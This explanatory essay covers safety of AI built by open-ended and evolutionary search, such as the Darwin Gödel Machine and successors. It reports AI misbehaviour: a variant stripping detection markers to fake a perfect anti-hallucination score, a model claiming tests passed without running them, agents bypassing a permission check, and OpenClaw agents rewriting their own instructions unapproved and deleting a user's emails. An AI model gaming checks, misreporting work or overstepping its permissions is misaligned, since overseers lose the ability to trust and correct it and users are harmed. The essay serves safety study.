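# Safety priorities for AI built by open-ended and evolutionary search

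## What open-ended search is and how it builds AI systems

Open-ended search is a set of computing methods that keep producing new and varied results, save the promising ones and build on them, without a fixed final target. The idea comes from artificial life, a research field that tries to recreate in software how biological evolution keeps producing new forms. Machine-learning researchers began to adopt it in the late 2010s, and since 2025 several groups have used it to build AI agents. In these systems, a program rewrites its own code, tests determine which new versions are kept, and the versions that are kept rewrite themselves in turn. Some researchers expect powerful AI to come from scaling up this approach.

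### Directed and open-ended search

Ordinary model training is directed search. The developer sets one objective, such as labelling images correctly, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score on it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the reward in directed search is nearly always a direct translation of what the developer wants, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is less directly tied to the goal. Someone trying to produce intelligence by imitating evolution would reward organisms for surviving and reproducing, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. The reward is a guess about which pressures tend to produce interesting things, and the developer hopes these will include the one they want.

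Open-ended and evolutionary search borrow variation, inheritance and selection from biology. Variation means making altered copies. Inheritance means that the copies keep most of what their parent had, so a useful change outlasts the copy in which it first appeared. Selection means that an evaluator (a test, a person or another model) determines which copies are copied in turn. Each agent, program or model the process produces is a variant, and its lineage is the line or tree of descent behind it. A variant's fitness is the number of descendants it actually leaves, which usually, but not necessarily, tracks the score the designer wrote.

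Many of these systems also keep an archive of earlier variants, from which the search picks parents. A simple hill-climbing method keeps only the current best variant, so it can fail when the route to a good result runs through worse ones. The archive preserves these intermediate results, which researchers call stepping stones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains alongside the agents that must cross them and occasionally moves an agent to a different terrain. Some of its agents solved terrains that direct training on those terrains could not solve.

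Language models made this approach more practical. In their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount that earlier self-improving programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights. A language model can propose a change in plain words and then write readable code for it, which means far fewer of the attempts are useless.

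### A definition in words and symbols

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness more precisely than "new and varied", which a random number generator would satisfy. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, such as programs, game strategies or scientific papers. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, an observer uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact $X_T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is.

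The system is *novel* to this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

This means that if the observer learns nothing after time $t$, then for every later artifact there is a still later one that the observer would find harder to predict.

The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

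Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's knowledge grows. The observer predicts the artifact better after studying a longer record. A system is open-ended for that observer when both conditions hold.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another lab's research papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still (novelty), but reading the earlier papers in a line of work makes the next one easier to predict (learnability). A television showing static is not open-ended, because it stops being surprising once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays surprising, but it is not open-ended either, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

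Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, counts as open-ended for expert players, who kept seeing strategies they had not foreseen and could learn from them. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from such strange moves. AdA, an agent trained on an automatically generated stream of 3D tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training. An ordinary language model trained on a fixed dataset does not qualify, at least for an observer who can model that dataset.

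The definition is strict because every addition to the record has to help, though Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which it only has to help with high probability. The definition is also hard to apply because the agent-building systems described below come with benchmark scores rather than prediction losses, so "open-ended" describes their design more than any measured property. For safety, the useful part of the definition is probably learnability. If people can no longer learn from what a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them, and they lose the ability to oversee it at about the same time.

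### AI-generating algorithms

Open-ended search doesn't have to be aimed at building AI. Tierra, a classic artificial-life system, filled a shared computer memory with self-copying programs, and these evolved parasites and then parasites of those parasites. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed using this sort of process to create general AI.

Clune contrasts two routes. On the "manual" path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (attention, memory, exploration methods and dozens more) and somebody eventually has to fit them all together. An AI-generating algorithm would do the inventing itself, starting from something simple. It needs three parts, which Clune calls pillars:

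- automatic search over the architectures of neural networks
- automatic search over the learning algorithms that train them
- automatic generation of the environments in which they learn

Clune considered the last of these the hardest, and in 2019 the least studied.

One argument for the proposal comes from the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, then hand-wrote only the feature detectors, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything, with better results. Clune expects that the methods of machine learning will also come to be learned rather than designed by hand. The other argument is that evolution, a process with no intelligence of its own, has already produced the human mind.

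That existence proof is limited, because it shows only what such a process can reach with a planet and billions of years to work with. Clune grants that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation and leaves open how to reduce it. Biologists also disagree about whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again if it were rerun. Clune judged, with high uncertainty, that the AI-generating path would more likely than not reach that level first.

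Open-ended search and AI-generating algorithms overlap but are not the same. As Hughes and colleagues note, an AI-generating algorithm whose goal was to pass a Turing test could stop producing anything new once it passed. AlphaGo, by contrast, is open-ended but will never be general.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies open-ended search to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, with Clune as one of the senior authors, introduced it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin version makes the change and tests it instead.

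The language model stays frozen while the scaffold evolves. The scaffold is the code around the model, made up of its prompts, its tools and the logic that determines what happens next. The loop starts with a deliberately simple agent that has one tool for running shell commands and another that can only display or overwrite whole files.

1. The search draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high-scoring variants that have few working children.
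2. A separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed, and writes up one general improvement in the form of a software issue.
3. The parent implements that improvement in its own code, which yields a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the very best variants get a further 140.
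5. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. Otherwise the search discards it.

The odds in step 1 follow an explicit formula. For a variant with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and the chance of selection is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless variant that solves half its tasks has weight 0.5. A childless variant that solves a fifth of them has weight of about 0.05, and so does a 50% variant that already has nine working children. So a neglected dud and a much-used star can stand an equal chance. Short of a perfect score, which takes a variant out of the draw, no variant's chance ever falls to zero.

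Each experiment ran in sandboxes with time limits for 80 iterations and made one new variant per iteration. A run on the more expensive benchmark took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The variants could rewrite their own code but could not change the archive or the selection formula.

By the strictest standard, this search is partly open-ended. It explores widely and keeps its failed attempts, but a fixed benchmark guides it. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended process would let the tasks evolve too.

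### What the runs achieved

The two benchmarks were SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real issues in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The runs used a version of SWE-bench whose tasks humans had checked were solvable, and the score on it rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the subset of Polyglot tasks that the search used, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the gain was a bit under a third smaller than on the subset.

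These numbers came from mundane changes. The evolved agents could view a specific range of lines in a file and replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task, using earlier attempts to inform later ones, and had a model choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
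|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working variant survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system loses nearly all of its improvement, because one bad rewrite then hampers every later version. Removing self-modification does much less harm, and the system still gains 19 of the original 30 points on SWE-bench. The archive therefore seems to matter more than the self-reference that gives the system its name.

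The exact gaps are uncertain. The no-archive and no-self-modification runs on SWE-bench cost about $10,000 each, less than half the cost of the full system. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point difference on that benchmark is hard to attribute to chance. The paper reports no comparable figure for SWE-bench.

Another possible objection is that the diagnosing model in step 2 could see SWE-bench's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no memorised answers. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, against 14.2% for the starting agent, which is probably better evidence against memorisation. But the improvements did not always transfer well. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved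 on Polyglot with a different model, the gain over the starting scaffold was about one point.

### Successors in 2026

These 2025 scores are now far behind current ones. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with an off-the-shelf scaffold. On this benchmark, better models have raised scores more than evolved scaffolds did.

The search methods have improved as well. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) had pairs of parents pool their experience before rewriting themselves. Their system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a baseline modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and a comparable number of variants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a variant learn from how a member of another lineage had handled the same task. Their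 method raised the score of an agent built on a small open model from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks.

Running these searches has become much cheaper. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap 2026 model. In about 43 hours and for about $45, the agent improved from 60.0% to 86.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the original benchmark. The run was smaller than the 2025 one, so the costs are not strictly comparable. On two benchmarks that the search had not used, the evolved agent did slightly worse than the one it started from. With a second model, it gained six points on one of them and nothing on the other. These results are hard to reconcile with the transfer that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025, and it remains unclear how much of what these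 searches find is general skill.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limit. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and it stayed fixed. The new version lets variants edit that procedure too. It roughly matched the original's gains in coding, and it also worked for predicting which research papers a conference would accept and for designing rewards for simulated robots. The paper states that none of this yet establishes unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

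### Where the safety worries come from

One worry about open-ended search is that its products are hard to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that the starting conditions are so far removed from the eventual products that even small changes to those conditions can have effects nobody could work out in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a mild example. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent includes two variants, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents, and nobody could have told from those scores that they would lead to the best agent. Still, the search produced better file-editing tools, and a frozen model and a narrow task leave limited room for surprise. Ecoffet and colleagues also allow that open-ended searches may have regularities that designers could learn to exploit.

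A variant's descent may also be hard to audit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every child has one parent and the archive stores each change, so a reviewer can in principle trace a variant's changes back through its ancestors. That gets harder when variants learn from each other across lineages, as they do in both of the stronger successors, because a flaw can then enter a variant from outside its own line. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants.

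Selection also favors traits that nobody wrote into the score. The formula in step 1 rewards benchmark scores and neglected parents, but a lineage also has to stay easy for a language model to edit, or its children break and it dies out. In the full Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new variants could still edit code, against 32.5% in the versions without an archive or without self-modification. Better coding skill may explain that whole difference, but ease of editing still affects which lineages last. Explicit scores can also go wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case of reward hacking, in which a variant raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

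Ren and colleagues have since removed task scores from the search entirely. In their method, a language model reads up to seven rewritten copies of an agent and merges the changes that seem to fit together, subject to automatic checks that the result runs. The method reached 85.6% on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, about level with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The prompt gives the model criteria, such as whether two changes conflict or add needless complexity, but a developer would have to find out which changes the model tends to select when it applies them over many generations.

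## Judging when a project needs safety measures of its own

Developers usually test a finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and release it if the results are acceptable. The results stay useful as long as the version in use is the one they tested. A system with an evolutionary loop keeps making altered versions of itself or its parts and building on some of them, so the test results may soon describe a version no longer in use.

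*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One produces an unsafe answer and keeps nothing from it. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high task score and reuses the skill in later work. A model trained on records of that work may pick up the same shortcut. A test that covered only the initial bypass would rate the two agents the same.

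### Five properties of an evolutionary loop

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. They are replying to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who argue that AI able to evolve is a class of risk of its own. Rana and Singh accept this but want a check that regulators can reproduce. The assessor would examine the whole system, including the tools and memory around the model, for five properties:

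- **Creation of instances.** The system can copy itself or start new agents on its own.
- **Heritable persistence.** Prompts, memories, tools, code, policies or adapters (small add-on sets of model weights) carry over into later versions.
- **Variation.** Something alters what carries over, for example by rewriting code, fine-tuning, merging models or making new tools.
- **Selection pressure.** Something favours some versions over others. This can be a reward or a benchmark, but also user engagement, sales, or simply surviving and evading control.
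- **Access to the outside world.** The system can use a browser, a command line, cloud computing, a robot or an institution's workflows.

Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also update the underlying model without resetting the environment. Such a run has no natural pause in which to test a new version. They also argue that an evolutionary loop makes familiar problems worse. Deception, for example, matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and win selection across deployments. They want assessors to ask whether a system can become a lineage.

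### How long changes last, what they reach and who makes them

Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems along three dimensions. *Persistence* is how long a change keeps its influence, from a single task to many later versions. *Mutable scope* is what the system may change. *Loop closure* is how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention, from setting tasks and getting feedback to proposing, choosing and committing changes.

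Their notation helps with mutable scope. They write the lasting state of a system at step $t$ as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the hardware and basic execution software, $A_t$ is what the agent has stored (memories, skills, tools and workflows) and $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters. In each round an updater $U_t$ proposes changes, an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice among them, and the chosen change turns $S_t$ into $S_{t+1}$. A system that can change only $A_t$ may pick up a bad habit. A system that can also change $U_t$ or $J_t$ may alter which habits it picks up and keeps from then on.

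Gong and colleagues use these dimensions to distinguish three forms of improvement. In local improvement, the system changes its behaviour during a task but does not keep the change afterwards. In persistent adaptation, changes carry over into later work. In recursive development, the system changes the procedure that produces, evaluates or accepts future changes.

You can't tell which form a system belongs to from a label such as "self-evolving". In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem. If it discards those tools after solving the problem, that is local improvement, and a developer who tests the agent on whole tasks will see most of the ways it can change. If it keeps them, the agent will differ from the one the developer tested by the time it starts its hundredth task.

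A system can rise on one dimension without rising on the others, and Gong and colleagues do not treat the dimensions as levels of intelligence. For example, a weak model may rewrite its instructions every night, and a very capable one may never modify itself.

### Applying the lists to four cases

OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that can work with a user's real accounts. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, SOUL.md. The user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues add that people now share "Self-Evolve" skills for OpenClaw, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

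The self-copying program in the table is hypothetical. It copies itself onto any machine it can reach and adapts its code to each one, and nobody decides which copies survive.

| | Single training run | Darwin Gödel Machine | OpenClaw, as reported | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of instances | No | Yes, one child per iteration | No report of it | Yes |
| Heritable persistence | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in code and prompts | Yes, in instructions and memory | Yes, in everything it copies |
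| Variation | Yes, weight updates | Yes, rewrites of its own code | Yes, edits to its own files | Yes, changes for each machine |
| Selection pressure | Yes, the training objective | Yes, mainly benchmark scores | Unclear | Yes, survival |
| Outside access | Little, unless training uses live tools | Little: a sandbox with limited network access | Yes, including a real email inbox | Yes |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model | The whole run, through the archive | Across sessions | As long as any copy survives |
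| Mutable scope | Weights | Scaffold, but not the model, archive or parent selection | Configuration, prompts and memory | Any code and files it carries |
| Loop closure | Low: people choose the data, the objective and when to stop | High within a run, but people choose the tasks | High: the agent commits edits without the user | Complete |

The lists give the most different results for OpenClaw. Nobody has reported that the agent copied itself, and it is hard to say what selected one version of its instructions over another, so a strict assessor using the five properties could conclude that it has no evolutionary loop. On the three dimensions it looks more serious, because the agent changed its own standing instructions, the change lasted, and no person approved it. The three dimensions seem the better guide here, because an agent that edits its own instructions can do harm without copying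 itself.

The five properties work better than the three dimensions for a simpler self-copying program that spreads exact copies and never edits itself. Its mutable scope is empty, so it would barely register on two of the three dimensions. Gong and colleagues mention propagation when they discuss safeguards, but they have no separate dimension for copying or outside access.

An ordinary training run has three of the five properties, since its weights persist, updates vary them, and the objective selects among behaviours. Counting properties would therefore flag nearly every model. Rana and Singh presumably mean that the properties must work together as a loop, but they don't say how many of them the loop needs.

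The five properties also don't distinguish the Darwin Gödel Machine from Hyperagents, which can also edit its own improvement procedure. Mutable scope captures that difference, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction. Even so, the Darwin Gödel Machine only partly fits Gong and colleagues' categories. Its process is recursive because the agent modifies itself, but the rule for choosing parents stays fixed.

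Not every failure of an adaptive agent is evolutionary. In another OpenClaw incident that Sheth and colleagues relay, an agent began deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent had been told to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its software shortened the record of a long task to save space. By Gong and colleagues' definition, this is a local failure unless it affects later versions or updates. Ordinary testing could catch it if the test tasks were long enough. The edits to SOUL.md are harder to catch before release because the new instructions don't exist at that point. Both incidents come from second-hand reports, so they illustrate what can go wrong but don't establish how often it happens.

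### Where to draw the line

Despite their paper's title, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. They offer conditions for release that a system either meets or fails:

- It cannot acquire cloud resources by itself.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Its variants carry signatures, and the developer can revoke them.
- It runs in a sandbox.
- An independent log records its high-risk tool calls.
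- It passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance.

They would also require developers to keep lineage records. These conditions cover what a developer should do once a project counts as evolvable, but not when it starts to count. Gong and colleagues give no cut-off either, but say that safeguards should scale with a change's scope, persistence and potential to spread, and that changes to shared components, evaluators or update procedures need the strongest checks. Sheth and colleagues place systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, so whoever writes the plan still has to choose the cut-off.

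A written threshold wouldn't end disagreement about which projects need their own safety measures. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the related risk of automated AI research. Staff at METR, an evaluation organisation, had seen extensive private data when they wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

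The most useful test for a safety plan is probably whether a change the system makes to itself can reach later versions or sessions before anyone checks the result for safety. The training run passes if the developers test the finished model and leave it alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine fails because its benchmarks measure coding ability, and a new agent can become the parent of later ones without any safety test. Its sandbox limits the damage, and Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the evolved agents in real development work. OpenClaw also fails, and it has access to a real inbox, while the self-copying program fails completely.

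Even a chatbot that remembers a user's name would meet this test, so the assessor must also consider what the change can affect. Remembering a name gives the chatbot no new powers, but a new standing instruction, tool or permission might. A change to the evaluator affects every later version.

### Signs that open-ended search has become a main route to capability

The assessment above applies to individual projects. How much the whole field should worry about evolutionary loops depends partly on whether open-ended search becomes a main way of making AI more capable. Three measurements would help settle this.

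One is the share of gains that the search itself finds. Developers can estimate it by trying old and new scaffolds with old and new models. Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison on SWE-bench:

| | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (newer) | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the starting scaffold, the newer model scored no higher than the older one, while the evolved scaffold added at least 30 points with either model. Measured against the starting scaffold, nearly all the improvement came from the search, but Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made that scaffold simple. The evolved agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers, and it did worse than the best proprietary ones. On Polyglot, it did far better than Aider, a coding tool that its human developers had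 tested against that benchmark for over a year. The fairest baseline is the best scaffold people have built for the same model, and against that baseline the evidence from 2025 is mixed.

Another measurement is the share of research steps that AI completes unaided. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of this kind. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how it works. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Its model Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad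 prompt while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, so on a strict reading the unaided share was still zero. An obvious weakness of the method is that Anthropic's own model supplied the ratings.

The most direct evidence would come from removing the archive or self-modification and seeing whether the gain disappears. Gong and colleagues set out a suitable comparison, which they designed mainly for safety measurements. Two copies of a system start from matched configurations, and one of them has a single channel of change frozen. After $h$ further steps, the effect of that channel on some measurement $g$ is

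$$\Gamma_{t,h}[g] = \mathbb{E}\left[g(Z_{t+h}^{\text{evolve}}) - g(Z_{t+h}^{\text{freeze}})\right],$$

where $Z$ covers the system, its environment, its evaluator and its updater. The 2025 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive or without self-modification were a rough version of this test, and the loss was larger without the archive. But they involved a small research system with a frozen model. To show that open-ended search drives capability at the frontier, a leading developer would have to find a similar loss when it removed such a component from the process that builds its best models.

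Automated research doesn't necessarily involve open-ended search. An agent can run fifty experiments for a researcher unaided, without using an archive, variants or inheritance. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The central estimate covers AI assistance of every kind, so even if it is right, it can't show how much of the acceleration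 came from evolutionary methods.

By late 2026 automated research was growing fast, but the case for open-ended search as a main route was still weak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the tasks its researchers hand to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The newest evolutionary coding systems beat the Darwin Gödel Machine, but better models with off-the-shelf scaffolds have raised SWE-bench scores further.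 AI may also be starting to supply ideas as well as labour. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI staff credit people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but say that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent can contribute such an insight without any evolutionary loop, so this is evidence of automated research but only weak evidence of open-ended search.

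## Finding out what the search really selects for

Once a developer has decided that a project needs its own safety plan, the next step is to work out which variants the search favours. This depends only partly on the score in the code. A variant can also leave many descendants because it is easy to copy, gets past a filter, or has interfered with the evaluator. Whatever the reason, its traits will tend to spread, including unwanted ones.

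### Three levels of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that people easily confuse when they discuss a search's purpose. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get. It usually includes safety implicitly, since a person who sets out to build general AI presumably wants it to do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are what the experimenter writes into the algorithm to achieve it, such as a benchmark score or a rule that organisms must survive in order to reproduce. The *agent incentives* are the goals that the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

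Human hunger is an agent incentive. It led our ancestors to eat enough to survive and have children, but it became a poor stand-in for survival when the environment changed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

| | Biological evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | None | A better coding agent that is safe to use |
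| Explicit incentives | Survive and reproduce | Score well, have few working children, still be able to edit code |
| Agent incentives | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Mostly whatever the frozen language model already had |

Any two rows can fail to match. If the explicit incentives miss part of the ideal objective, the search will reward the wrong variants. If the agents learn to pursue a proxy for the explicit incentives, they may behave well during the search and badly after release. The Darwin Gödel Machine has limited room for this second failure because its model is frozen, but a search that also retrained the model would have more room for it.

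### Whether it can be good for agents to depart from the search's incentives

AI safety researchers mostly treat a gap between an agent's goals and the incentives that shaped it as a danger, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it can also be good. As an example, they consider human evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use contraception and do not devote themselves to having as many descendants as possible. Humans also use reason, which at first served survival and reproduction, to ask where their desires come from and whether those desires are worth having. A society that cared only about reproduction would drop love, justice and creativity as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans "transcending" evolution's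 incentive, and that designers may want the products of open-ended search to do something similar.

One problem with this argument is that humans are judging the outcome by an objective they supplied afterwards, since evolution had none, and they naturally approve of human values. A developer running a search is in evolution's position, not humanity's. An agent that abandoned its developer's incentives would presumably also approve of the result if it judged by its new values.

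The same gap between human drives and reproductive success that gave us contraception and (perhaps) justice also gave us obesity and addiction, so we can't predict from the existence of a gap whether its effects will be good or bad. We can't predict this from an agent's intelligence either. According to the orthogonality thesis, how well an agent pursues goals is independent of what those goals are, and Ecoffet and colleagues grant that the thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. They add that agents might reason their way to human-like moral judgments if there are objective moral truths, but philosophers disagree about whether there are any.

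I think a weaker version of the claim survives.

A coding agent that declines to cheat on a test departs from its explicit incentive in a way its developer would welcome. But a safety plan can't assume that other departures will be welcome too. Someone has to compare each one with the ideal objective, so the developer must first write that objective down.

### Fitness that nobody wrote into the score

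Ecoffet and colleagues define the explicit incentives both as what the experimenter implements and as the actual pressure driving the search, but these can differ. The clearest examples come from digital evolution, where the programs are plainly too simple to plan.

Tierra, the artificial-life system with the parasites, had no score. Tom Ray built it in 1990 and filled it with programs that copied themselves imperfectly. The system killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ray expected to spend years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

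The parasites arose from a detail of the addressing system. A Tierra program found the next piece of code to run by searching for a matching pattern, which could be in its own code or a neighbour's. A program without a copying routine could therefore run its neighbour's. Such programs spread because they were shorter and took less time to copy. Programs whose patterns didn't match were immune until parasites evolved that got around this immunity. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. This is an example of emergent fitness, because the parasites' advantage came from the time needed for copying and the rule for finding code. Predicting the parasites would have required examining both.

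In Avida, a similar system, the researcher did write a rule, but the organisms evolved a way around it. Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from getting faster at replicating. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then started to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

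Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. That helped, but replication rates still rose. Avida organisms replicate faster when they perform certain tasks, and the new organisms performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

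This required no intelligence, because the filter removed mutants that replicated fast in the test and left those that replicated fast only elsewhere. A search that discards variants for failing a safety test could have the same problem, because the test favours both safe variants and unsafe ones that happen to pass. How much it favours each will depend on how easily variation can produce an unsafe variant that passes. Avida's organisms presumably had far more generations in which to evolve this behaviour than the 80 variants in a Darwin Gödel Machine run.

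Lehman and colleagues' collection contains 32 anecdotes, chosen because they were surprising, so it can't show how often such surprises happen. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more recent case. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind their agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers set up a separate run to see whether the search could fix these hallucinations.

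Each variant attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, and its final score was the average over them. On each task, it earned one point if its log contained no hallucinated tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The agent's software put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and instructed them not to change the markers.

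Variant 96, one of two that stood out from the 150 iterations, scored 1.67, the score an agent would get with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial but honest solution, although deleting an invented report does not stop the model from inventing it.

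Variant 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector used to find invented tool calls, so the model could still invent them without being detected.

The edit looked like routine tidying because it put the same information into a neater data structure, with a code comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for might well have approved it.

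This was one run on three tasks, so it can't show how often such hacks occur. Zhang and colleagues report that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but they give no rates. The run does show that hiding the checks and forbidding the change were not enough to prevent the hack, and that the cheat scored higher than the best honest attempt.

### Other evaluators that failed

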